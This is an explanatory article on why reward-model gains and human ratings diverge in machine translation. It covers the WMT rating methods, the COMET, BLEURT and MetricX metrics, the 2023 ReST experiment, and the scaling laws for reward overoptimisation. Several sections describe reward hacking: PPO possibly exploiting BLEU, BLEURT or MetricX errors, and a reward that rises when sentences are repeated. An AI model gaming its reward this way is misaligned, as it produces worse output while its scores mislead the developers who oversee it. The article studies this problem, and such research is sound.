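# Why reward model gains and human ratings diverge in machine translation

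## What are reward models and human ratings in machine translation?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one language into another. Modern systems are neural networks that assign a probability to each possible translation of a source sentence. In reinforcement learning terms, this probability distribution is the policy. The policy first learns by imitating human translations. Developers can then train it further to produce translations that score higher on a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a translation.

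Collecting human ratings takes time and money, whereas a reward model predicts them almost instantly. Using its scores in place of human ratings works as long as the scores track the ratings. When they don't, the scores can rise more than the human ratings do, rank systems differently, or rise while the translations get worse.

Most of the ratings come from WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation. Research groups and companies submit translations of a common test set, and the organisers have people rate them. The ratings determine how the systems rank, and researchers later use them to train networks that predict ratings. Such a network is called a learned metric when researchers use it to evaluate translation systems, and a reward model when they use it to train them. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* that translation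 researchers can reuse an existing metric as a reward, whereas most other applications need a new reward model.

### How people rate translations

WMT has changed its rating method several times. Its first campaign used five-point scales for adequacy (how much of the meaning the translation keeps) and fluency (how natural the text is). From 2008 to 2016, raters ranked competing translations. In direct assessment (DA), the official method from 2017, a rater gives a translation one score between 0 and 100.

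DA is cheap and needs no specialist training, so it covers nearly 50 language pairs. But a DA score does not show where an error is or what kind it is, and raters use the scale differently. Researchers often correct for differences in scale use by adjusting each rater's scores for that rater's own average and spread. It is harder to correct for raters' lack of expertise. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate leading entries from WMT 2020. The professionals ranked one English-to-German human translation third, behind only the two other human translations, although it had come last of ten in WMT's own scores.

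Those professionals used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a protocol in which the rater highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity. Freitag and colleagues assigned 5 points to a major error, 1 to a minor one, 0.1 to a minor punctuation error and 25 to a passage too garbled to analyse. The points are added up for each segment (a sentence or short passage), so one major and two minor errors make 7. Their raters marked at most five errors per segment, so scores range from 0, the best, to 25.

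MQM thus records what went wrong and where, but it gives no credit for merit beyond the absence of errors, so two translations with no marked errors tie even if readers would prefer one. The total penalty also grows with length. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text with two major errors. If the text and its translation are repeated, the penalty doubles from 10 to 20 although the quality is the same. The paper also estimates that annotating a segment costs up to roughly ten times as much with MQM as with DA.

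The size of an MQM score depends heavily on who marks the errors. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated part of a WMT campaign with different MQM professionals, the new raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the original raters had marked 3.37. Even so, the two sets of scores ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order.

Error span annotation (ESA), which the same paper introduced, combines the two methods. The rater marks major and minor errors without naming their category, then gives an overall score from 0 to 100. Using ESA, bilingual speakers and translators without MQM training matched the original WMT ranking as well as the repeated MQM campaign did. But because ESA doesn't record the type of error, it can't distinguish a gain in adequacy from a gain in fluency. This matters because the two can favour different systems. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (Shayegh, Peter and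 colleagues, 2025) found that they did so in 26 to 33% of the system pairs examined. Any single score has to favour one or the other, and the study found that current metrics mostly favour adequacy.

Raters can also compare several translations side by side. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) compared three methods: ordinary MQM, MQM on two translations at once, and simply choosing the better of two translations. For English to German, agreement between raters (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.23 with ordinary MQM to 0.36 with side-by-side MQM, but only to 0.24 with the simple choice. The simple choice costs about a third less than MQM, but it misses some subtle differences and doesn't show whether both translations are good or both are poor.

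Contrastive ESA combines absolute scores with comparisons between translations. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026) tested it with professional translators rating English-to-Japanese translations. Showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two raters fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100. WMT (2026) chose the protocol for its current campaign.

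Here too, the number of translations raters saw at once affected the size of the scores but barely changed the systems' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Laniqo, the weakest system in the test, by 22.4 points when raters saw one translation at a time and by 16.7 when they saw two.

### How a network learns to predict the ratings

COMET, BLEURT and MetricX are three families of learned metrics often used in work on translation rewards. All three start from a network that has already learned to represent language from large amounts of unrated text, because rated translations are scarce.

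*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained to fill in missing words in many languages, to turn the source sentence, the candidate translation and a human reference translation into one vector each. It multiplies these vectors element by element, takes their absolute differences, and passes the results to a small network that outputs one number. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the predicted and human scores across the rated translations. Rei and colleagues also trained a version on pairs of translations in which raters had scored one higher. That version learns to place the higher-rated translation closer to the source and the reference than the lower-rated one, by at least a fixed margin.

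BLEURT, in its original form, compares an English candidate with an English reference and ignores the source. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) started with BERT, an earlier encoder, and first trained it on about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs. They made the pairs by paraphrasing or damaging passages from Wikipedia, and used automatic measures such as word overlap as training targets. They then trained the network on WMT ratings, again with squared error. They added the first stage partly to guard against what they call quality drift, in which a metric trained on old ratings fails to distinguish between newer, better systems.

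MetricX uses much larger networks. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters, first on DA scores and then on a mixture of MQM and DA scores. It also added artificial examples of errors that learned metrics tend to miss, such as translations that leave out part of the source. The metric's scores follow the MQM scale, on which lower is better, so using them as a reward requires reversing the sign. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) switched MetricX to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and added an input label specifying whether to predict an MQM or an ESA score.

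Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation without a human reference. MetricX-24 can score with or without a reference because only some of its training examples include one. QE is convenient for training a policy because it can score translations of any text, even text nobody has translated before.

Squared error treats every human score as a target to hit, although raters often disagree. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, therefore trained a reward model on comparisons alone. For a preferred translation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ the loss is

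−log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) − m )

where r is the predicted reward, m is the difference between the two human ratings, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred translation pulls ahead. With the same encoder, this model agreed with human raters on the order of systems more often than a COMET model trained by regression. The loss fixes only differences, however, and in early runs the rewards grew without limit until Tan and Monz penalised values outside the range −3 to 3.

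### How a reward model steers a translation model

Write R(x, y) for the reward model's score of translation y of source x, and π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to y. Training aims to maximise

J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ], with x drawn from the source texts and y drawn from π(· | x)

where E stands for the average. A reward model that needs a reference takes it as a further input. In ordinary training the example translations stay fixed. Here the average runs over the policy's own translations, so the texts that the reward model has to judge change as the policy changes.

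Developers pursue a high expected reward in four main ways, and only the first two alter the network's weights.

- **Fine-tuning on high-scoring samples.** A model generates several translations per source, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy on those above a threshold as if people had written them. ReST, a 2023 experiment whose reward gains human raters later checked, used this method. The model that supplied the samples is the behaviour policy. Ramos and colleagues applied a similar filter to existing parallel text and found that quality, by automatic metrics, declined once the English–German set grew past about 500,000 pairs.

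- **Online reinforcement learning.** The policy translates a batch of sentences, the reward model scores the results, and an update makes the better-scoring translations more probable. The cycle then repeats with fresh translations. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm, limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. Ramos and colleagues ran it with COMET and with its reference-free version as rewards.

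- **Best-of-n sampling.** The policy produces n candidates and the system outputs the one with the highest QE score. This takes n scorings per sentence.

- **Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.** The system compares every candidate with every other one, using a reference-based metric u that treats the other candidates as stand-in references. It outputs the y with the highest average (1/n) Σ u(y′, y) over the candidates y′. With 100 candidates that means about 10,000 comparisons, against 100 scorings for best-of-n.

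Selecting among candidate translations changes what a user receives without changing the model's weights, so it can make reward model scores and human ratings diverge, just as training can. For this reason, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic results may be biased towards systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding, and defers to the human ranking.

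### How far the policy has moved

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the trained policy π and the behaviour policy μ, on a source sentence x, it is

KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ), summed over all translations y

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between a translation's probability under the trained policy π and its probability under μ, taken over translations drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as π gives more probability to translations that μ would rarely produce.

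Suppose a sentence has two possible translations. μ assigns each a probability of 50%, while π assigns them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of π from μ is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping π and μ gives about 0.51, so the order matters. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 candidates.

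KL divergence measures how far a translation model has moved from its starting point, whether its translations have improved or worsened. It matters because a reward model tends to be less accurate on translations unlike those in its training data.

### Reward gain, human gain and the gap between them

A system's reward gain is its average reward model score minus that of a baseline, usually the policy before the extra training. The human gain is the same difference in average human ratings. Both gains need to be measured on the same source texts, and human raters need to follow the same protocol for both systems.

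The gap is any disagreement between the gain in reward model score and the gain in human ratings. It takes three forms. To illustrate them, suppose three systems share a baseline and both scores use comparable scales from 0 to 100.

| System | Reward gain | Human gain | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +3 | The human gain is smaller than the reward gain |
| B | +6 | +1 | B beats A on reward, while raters prefer A |
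| C | +8 | −2 | The reward rose and the translations got worse |

A developer who ships system A makes a real improvement but overstates its size. One who picks B over A chooses the smaller of two improvements, and one who ships C makes translations worse. C is also a case of overoptimisation if human ratings rose earlier in its training and then fell.

Rewards and human ratings seldom use comparable scales. WMT (2025) describes ESA as a scale from 0 to 100 and MQM as points deducted from zero, while ReMedy's raw rewards lie mostly between −3 and 3. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the reward gain by ten without changing any translation, the order of the systems, or the sign of each gain. When the scales differ, rewards and human ratings can therefore be compared directly only on how they rank systems and whether they rise or fall.

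To compare the size of a reward gain with that of a human rating gain, one has to fit a conversion between the two scales, using translations that have both a reward score and a human rating. MetricX-25 comes with such a conversion, since Juraska and colleagues rescale its output to ESA or MQM points. But they trained it on ratings of WMT entries, and a conversion that fits those entries may fail on the output of a policy whose translations no longer resemble them.

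## What did the 2023 ReST experiment find when human raters checked its reward gains?

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, trained translation models to score higher on a reward model and then asked people to rate the results. Raters scored every ReST-trained model above the model it started from. But their ranking of the trained models differed from the ranking by reward, and a second round of sampling, which raised the reward again, brought no further gain in human scores. The researchers suggested, on weaker evidence than they had for the mismatch itself, that the reward model becomes less accurate as the translation model moves away from its starting point.

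### How ReST trains a translation model

ReST starts from a policy trained to imitate human translations. This supervised model is the baseline for every gain reported below. Training then alternates between Grow and Improve steps.

In a Grow step, the current policy translates each source sentence in the training set many times. The developer adds these samples to the original human translations, and the reward model scores the whole collection. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely translations slightly more than the policy's own probabilities do. They found that the samples often covered a broad range of rewards at this setting.

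In an Improve step, the developer keeps only the translations that score above a threshold τ and fine-tunes the policy on them. Training minimises

J(θ) = E[ F(x, y; τ) · L(x, y; θ) ]

where θ stands for the policy's weights, F is 1 if R(x, y) > τ and 0 otherwise, and L is the training loss. In the standard version L is −log π(y | x), the same loss as in ordinary imitation of human translations. The reward therefore decides only which translations the policy imitates. With a threshold of 0.8, a translation that scores 0.99 counts no more than one that scores 0.81.

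The next Improve step raises the threshold and starts from the previous step's policy. Fewer translations pass each time, so the team lowers the learning rate to limit overfitting. They scaled rewards from 0 to 1 and took their thresholds from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. They ran each step for 500,000 updates and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward. They left the human translations in the mixture to stop the policy from drifting too far. But those translations also have to pass the threshold, so the reward model's scores also determine which human examples remain.

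After the last Improve step, a new Grow step can draw samples from the improved policy. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so several Improve steps use the samples from one Grow step.

A single threshold can leave a hard sentence with no training examples. The team also tried a separate threshold for each source sentence, based on its candidates' scores, and got broadly similar rewards.

They ran ReST on three datasets, each with a different language pair:

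| Dataset | Translation direction | Samples per source sentence | Translations after a Grow step | Evaluation samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2014 | German to English | 100 | 16 million | 7,466 |
| WMT 2020 | Chinese to English | 25 | 890 million | 2,000 |
| Web Domain, internal to Google | English to Chinese | 1,000 | 3 million | 6,000 |

### The reward model and its unit tests

The reward model was a version of MetricX that scores a translation from the source alone. Gulcehre and colleagues chose it over a reference-based metric because reference-based metrics favour translations that resemble the reference, even where the reference is wrong or incomplete. A reference-free model can also identify a translation that is better than the reference. They accepted that this choice carried a greater risk of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the reward model's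 errors.

During development, the ReST team ran "unit tests" on the reward model, using hand-made cases such as reordered or repeated sentences to check whether the score changed sensibly. They chose the most robust reference-free model available to them, but its reward occasionally rose when they repeated a sentence, regardless of the translation's initial quality. A policy could therefore learn to earn reward by repeating itself. The team doesn't report how often the flaw appeared or whether the trained policies repeated themselves more than the baseline did.

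Other researchers had already built public tests of the same kind, such as *ACES* (2022), which covers errors ranging from added or missing characters to mistranslated ambiguous words. In 2024, Juraska and colleagues were still training MetricX to catch fluent translations unrelated to the source.

### How far the reward rose

On IWSLT 2014, the average rewards, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows:

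| Training method | Average reward | Reward gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 70.9 | – |
| ReST, one Grow step and no Improve steps | 71.9 | +1.0 |
| ReST, one Grow step and four Improve steps | 77.8 | +6.9 |
| ReST, two Grow steps with three Improve steps | 83.1 | +12.2 |
| Online PPO | 71.6 | +0.7 |

Training on all the samples added one point. Filtering them added nearly six more, and the second Grow step added another 5.3. On the Web Domain data, the second Grow step added only 0.8.

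Best-of-n sampling raised the reward again. The best ReST policy needed fewer than 10 candidates per sentence to match the reward the baseline reached with 200. With 200 candidates and three Improve steps, ReST reached the maximum reward of 1, higher than the human reference translations scored. Further improvements cannot raise a reward that is already at its maximum, and damage to the translations may not lower it.

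The experiment also used the reward model that produced these scores to select training examples and checkpoints. The scores on unseen sentences show that ReST is good at raising the reward model's score, but they don't establish whether the translations improved. The comparison with PPO gives an early reason for caution about assuming they did.

PPO's reward ended barely above the baseline's, while its BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference, fell by nearly 8 points. ReST's BLEU score did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign of potential reward hacking. They had also seen PPO quickly learn to exploit BLEU and BLEURT when either served as the reward.

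Unstable training could also explain the fall. The team took its PPO setup from Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022), who had reported in *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* that PPO's performance could collapse partway through training. Their runs used BLEU as both the reward and the evaluation metric, so errors in a learned reward model can't have caused the collapse. They blamed PPO's practice of subtracting the average reward over a batch of different source sentences. This gives a hard sentence mostly negative rewards, even for its better translations, and an easy one mostly positive rewards.

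Donato and colleagues also trained a policy on the same German–English dataset, using a more stable algorithm of their own and BLEURT, a learned metric, as the reward. The policy scored 29.5 BLEU, 0.6 points below the supervised baseline's 30.1. PPO lost far more BLEU in the ReST experiment, although the reward models differed.

Instability alone doesn't explain everything either. If PPO had started to produce bad translations, an accurate reward model should have scored them lower, but the average reward stayed slightly above the baseline. Assuming that the reward and the BLEU score describe the same checkpoint, MetricX either scored bad translations too highly or correctly gave high scores to acceptable translations worded differently from the reference. Human ratings could have shown which, but the team reports none for PPO.

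### What the raters preferred

Human raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the baseline and one from a ReST policy, and scored each translation from 0 to 6.

All the ReST policies had a positive human gain, so translations did not become worse than they were at the start as the reward rose. But the policies with the largest reward gains did not have the largest human gains. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that one Grow step was best by human score, even though rewards kept rising with more. A developer who chose between these policies by reward would have run a second round of sampling and ended up with a policy that raters liked less. If the human scores did peak after one Grow step, the second was a case of overoptimisation.

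The choice of training loss also affected the ranking. Plain imitation of the filtered samples produced the highest rewards. A loss called B-VMPO produced lower rewards, yet raters gave its translations high scores. B-VMPO trains an extra network, the value function, to predict from a partial translation how much reward the finished one will get. It also adds a penalty for moving away from the baseline:

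L = L_VMPO + λ · KL(π_β ‖ π)

Here L_VMPO is the reward-maximizing part of the loss, π_β is the baseline policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is large when the trained policy assigns low probability to translations that the baseline often produces.

Gulcehre and colleagues credit the value function and the penalty with preventing overfitting to the reward model. But they did not test either one alone, and the penalty's weight, λ, shrank from 1 to 0.00001 during training, so the penalty had almost no effect by the end. Perhaps raters liked the B-VMPO translations simply because that policy had been optimized less against the reward model. In that case, stopping plain imitation earlier might have worked just as well.

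It is hard to judge how reliable the human ranking is. The team calls the improvement over the baseline significant but doesn't name a statistical test or state how many raters took part, how many sentences they rated or how well they agreed. For comparison, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported a side-by-side check on 500 examples and gave that small sample as one possible reason why raters saw barely any improvement from reinforcement learning.

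The experiment's design adds to the uncertainty about how the ReST policies rank. Raters compared each policy with the baseline, so ranking the policies means comparing their human gains, each of which has its own sampling error. The finding that all of them beat the baseline is more reliable than the ranking.

### Does distance explain the mismatch?

The authors attribute the mismatch between reward gains and human ratings to the reward model, which only approximates human preferences. They argue that it handles out-of-distribution translations badly and generalises worse as the policy moves away from the behaviour policy, which happens as Grow and Improve steps accumulate. They propose refitting the reward model on human ratings of the latest outputs but leave this for future work.

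Testing this explanation requires measuring the reward model's accuracy at several distances from the baseline policy. Gulcehre and colleagues report neither its accuracy after each step nor the KL divergence of any trained policy from the baseline. Their appendix does plot human scores against rewards on IWSLT and WMT, for the baseline and for a ReST policy after one Grow step and four Improve steps. The rewards are fairly close together for translations that raters scored above 3 but vary widely for those scored 3 or lower, so a poor translation can receive a high reward.

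The baseline's own translations show the same wide spread, so distance from the baseline can't be the cause. The appendix suggests that the spread arises because the reward model was trained on too few poor translations. Its training data came from ratings collected for WMT's 2021 metrics task, most of which were of good translations.

This second explanation is hard to reconcile with the first. If ReST improves the translations, as the raters' scores indicate, fewer of them fall in the range where the reward model is unreliable, so its overall accuracy should rise during training. Accuracy would fall only if the reward model were less accurate on the trained policy's translations than on equally good ones from the baseline, and the authors don't report that comparison.

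KL divergence from the baseline may also not be the distance that matters, because it doesn't show how close the policy's translations are to the reward model's training data. The reward model was trained on translations by WMT entrants, while the ReST baseline on IWSLT was a small network trained on a different dataset, so the baseline's translations may have been unlike the reward model's training data from the start. As the policy's translations improve, they could become more like the WMT entries even while the policy moves away from the baseline.

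The reward scale may explain part of the pattern in the plots. Rewards can't exceed 1, so those of good translations have little room to spread upwards. A narrow spread near the top doesn't show that the reward model can distinguish good translations from very good ones, which it has to do late in training.

Unreliability on poor translations could still cause the mismatch, even if the reward model's accuracy never changed. The cause would be the filter. As an invented example, take 10,000 samples, of which 8,000 are good translations and 2,000 are poor. The good ones have an average reward of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The poor ones average 0.65, but with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both sets of rewards follow a normal distribution, ReST's thresholds would keep these numbers:

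| Threshold | Good translations kept | Poor translations kept | Share of poor translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 7,818 | 739 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 317 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 182 | 96 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 11 | 46 | 81% |

Moderate thresholds remove most of the poor translations. High thresholds also remove nearly all the good ones, leaving mostly poor translations that the reward model scores too highly. A policy trained on these sets could improve at first and then get worse while its reward kept rising. Real rewards may not follow these distributions, but the example shows that training on a reward model's scores can make translations worse even if the reward model doesn't become less accurate.

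Overfitting to the training sentences is another possible explanation. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a simplified ReST to mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Even there, gains diminished after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems. A second Grow step can therefore give disappointing results even without a faulty learned reward. But the translation rewards in the ReST experiment kept rising on unseen sentences, which wouldn't be expected if the policy had merely memorised its training set.

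Finally, the way humans scored the translations may explain part of the divergence. WMT's *Shared Task* for 2021 judged metrics against MQM, in which experts mark errors, because WMT's usual ratings had correlated poorly with those of experts. The raters in the ReST experiment instead gave overall scores from 0 to 6. The two methods can rank systems differently, so even a reward model that predicted MQM scores perfectly might not reproduce the ReST raters' ranking.

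### An experiment that could separate the explanations

In a follow-up experiment, researchers could save the policy after every Improve step and record its KL divergence from the baseline. Two independent panels would rate every policy's translations of the same source sentences, using the protocol that produced the reward model's training data. Comparing the panels would show how repeatable the human ranking is. The ratings would also supply the missing curve of reward model accuracy against KL divergence.

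A falling curve would not prove that distance is the cause, because during ReST the policy moves both away from the baseline and towards whatever the reward model overrates. Separating these effects requires a control policy. The developer could create one by fine-tuning the baseline on samples chosen for something unrelated to quality, such as formal wording, until the control policy's KL divergence matches that of a ReST policy. The developer could also train a second reward model with extra ratings of poor translations from the baseline, then run ReST again with that model.

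The three main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The reward model loses accuracy with distance | It also loses accuracy on the control policy, even among translations that raters score equally |
| The reward model is unreliable on poor translations, and the filter selects the overrated ones | Its accuracy holds up on the control policy, and extra ratings of poor baseline translations narrow the gap |
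| The human ranking is mostly noise | The two panels disagree with each other about as much as either disagrees with the reward model |

More than one of these explanations could be true. An easier comparison would use Singh and colleagues' version of ReST, which starts every Improve step from the original model instead of the latest policy. They made this change to limit drift from the original model, and got comparable results on the task itself. In translation, it would produce policies that have learned from the same filtered samples but are probably closer to the baseline. If the gaps between reward and human ratings were just as large for those policies, distance from the baseline would be a less convincing explanation.

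The answer affects which ratings developers should pay for. If distance is the cause, they need new ratings each time the policy changes, but if poor translations are the cause, they could collect ratings of the baseline's worst outputs before training begins.

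## Why does a reward model become less accurate as the translation model changes?

Developers usually keep the reward model fixed during training, while the translation model's outputs change. Training favours translations that the reward model overrates, an effect known as selection. It can also produce kinds of translation that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, which is known as distribution shift.

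### Splitting the reward into human score and error

Suppose that rewards and human ratings use the same scale. For any translation, write

R = H + e

where R is the reward, H is the average score that human raters would give, and e is the reward model's error. A positive e means that the reward model overrates the translation. Averaging over the translations of the trained policy π and the behaviour policy μ, with μ as the baseline, gives

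reward gain − human gain = E_π[e] − E_μ[e]

The reward gain exceeds the human gain by the increase in the reward model's average error. A reward model that overrates every translation by 5 points still measures the gain correctly, because the 5 points cancel out. The two gains differ only if the average error changes as the translation model changes.

In the earlier example, the average errors of systems A, B and C rose by 1, 5 and 10 points. B beat A on reward because its error rose 4 points more than A's, while its human gain was only 2 points smaller.

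### How selection favours overrated translations

Suppose a sentence has many candidate translations, and the reward for each is its true quality H plus an error e, where H and e are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-n sampling selects the candidate with the highest reward, which can come from high quality or from a large positive error. Because quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of the selected candidate's reward on average. With 4 candidates, the selected one has an average reward of 1.46 and an average true quality of 0.73. With 200 candidates, these averages rise to 3.88 and 1.94.

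Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When H and e are independent and normal, the expected quality of a translation with reward r is

E[H | R = r] = E[H] + (r − E[H] − E[e]) · Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(e))

where Var stands for variance. With equal variances the fraction is one half. The human gain is then smaller than the reward gain but always rises with it, so the reward still ranks the two sampling methods correctly.

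A rare fault can reverse that ranking. Suppose that 1% of candidates have a fault that always earns the highest reward, although their true quality is −3:

| Candidates | Reward without faults | Quality without faults | Chance of at least one faulty candidate | Quality with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 9% | 0.70 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 39% | −0.22 |
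| 200 | 3.88 | 1.94 | 87% | −2.34 |

Quality peaks at about nine candidates. Beyond about 40, picking a candidate at random would give better translations than using the reward model. The reward model and the share of faulty candidates are the same in every row, so overoptimisation can happen without any distribution shift.

Selection can also make the reward model look less accurate than it is. Without faults, the correlation between reward and quality is 0.71 across all candidates. Among the winners, it is 0.57 for best-of-4 and about 0.37 for best-of-200. The winners' rewards are all high and close together, so most of the remaining differences in quality are ones the reward doesn't capture. A researcher who saw the correlation fall during training could mistake this effect for distribution shift.

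The halved gain depends on the assumption that errors are independent of quality. Training with squared error, as for COMET and BLEURT, tends to break this assumption. With enough data, it produces a reward model whose score equals the average human rating of the translations that receive that score. In the fault-free example, such a model would output R/2 instead of R. Best-of-200 would pick the same translation, but its reward would be 1.94, the same as its quality. If the training data included enough faulty translations, the model would also learn to score them low. A well-fitted reward model should therefore show little gap between reward and quality on translations like those it was trained on. The risk is a larger gap on translations that were too rare in the training data for the model to learn how to score them.

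### How repeated filtering spreads a rare fault

If one translation in a thousand has a particular fault, a random set of 500 rated translations has only a 39% chance of containing an example. Training the translation model on filtered samples, as in ReST (Gulcehre et al.), can then make the fault common.

Suppose that faulty translations always pass the filter and sound ones pass 10% of the time. If a share p of the samples is faulty before filtering, the share afterwards is

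p / (p + 0.1 · (1 − p))

If the policy learns to reproduce the filtered mix and the developer draws new samples from it each time, the fault spreads as follows:

| Rounds of filtering and training | Faulty share of the policy's output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of faulty to sound translations by ten, so after three rounds half of the output has a fault that appeared in one translation in a thousand when people rated the original policy. With a gentler filter that passes half of the sound translations, the ratio only doubles each round, and faulty translations take ten rounds to reach 50% of the output. The example shows how selection can cause distribution shift, although real policies don't copy their training data exactly, and human translations in the mixture would dilute the fault.

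### Why larger errors on unfamiliar translations matter

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate distribution shift. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then produces answers longer than any in the training data, to the point where extra words no longer help.

Larger errors in the reward model raise the average reward because selecting for high reward favours overrated translations. If the translation model instead drifted at random into unfamiliar translations, the reward model might overrate some and underrate others by equal amounts, which would leave the average unchanged.

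In the earlier calculation, quality and the reward model's error both had a standard deviation of 1. For a policy whose translations are unfamiliar to the reward model, the error's standard deviation might be 2, while that of quality stays at 1. The best-of-200 winner's average reward would then rise from 3.88 to 6.14, while its average quality would fall from 1.94 to 1.23. A developer comparing the two policies by reward would choose the worse one, even though neither produces a special fault. In this simple model, reward ranks policies reliably only if the reward model's errors are about equally large on each of them.

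### The scaling laws for overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues also measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and called it the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

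Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. The gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

- **Best-of-n sampling:** G(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- **Reinforcement learning with PPO:** G(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For PPO, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

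If α were 1 and β were 0.2 for best-of-n (invented values), the gain would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion candidates. The number of candidates needed therefore limits how much damage best-of-n can do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

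Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

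A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Improvement in the gold reward and overoptimisation both occurred at far higher KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

The team expected distribution shift to explain most of the eventual fall in gold reward. They argued that independent, normally distributed errors would shrink the gain but couldn't reverse it, but acknowledged that errors with another distribution could. The 1% fault is an example of such errors, so the curves alone don't show that distribution shift caused the fall.

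The PPO formula can also be used to predict the effect of refitting. Suppose the policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the stage distances add up to d, the final gold reward is higher by β · d · log k. Refitting would then reduce the erosion captured by β but not the loss from ordinary noise, which lowers α. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

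Their experiments involved no translation and no new human ratings. The gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made some of the same errors, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal those errors. The PPO formula can't hold for very small changes to the policy, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches 0.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. The PPO formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than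 the evidence for either exact formula.

### How much preference data can support

The 2022 laws didn't include a clear formula for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the quality of each possible response is independent of the others and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons as training data and a KL divergence of at most K from the starting policy, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

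σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the probability that a given response suits a given prompt. The limit K applies because a policy that stays close to its start can't concentrate on the best responses. The other limit applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, in this model, provide no information about the rest.

Best-of-200 has a KL divergence of about 4.3, which caps the gain at 2.9σ. A perfect reward model would achieve 2.75σ, compared with 1.94σ for the noisy one in the first example. If KL divergence isn't the limit and p is 1, the gain is at most 4.9σ with 100,000 comparisons and 5.4σ with a million, so ten times the data raises the cap by only 9%.

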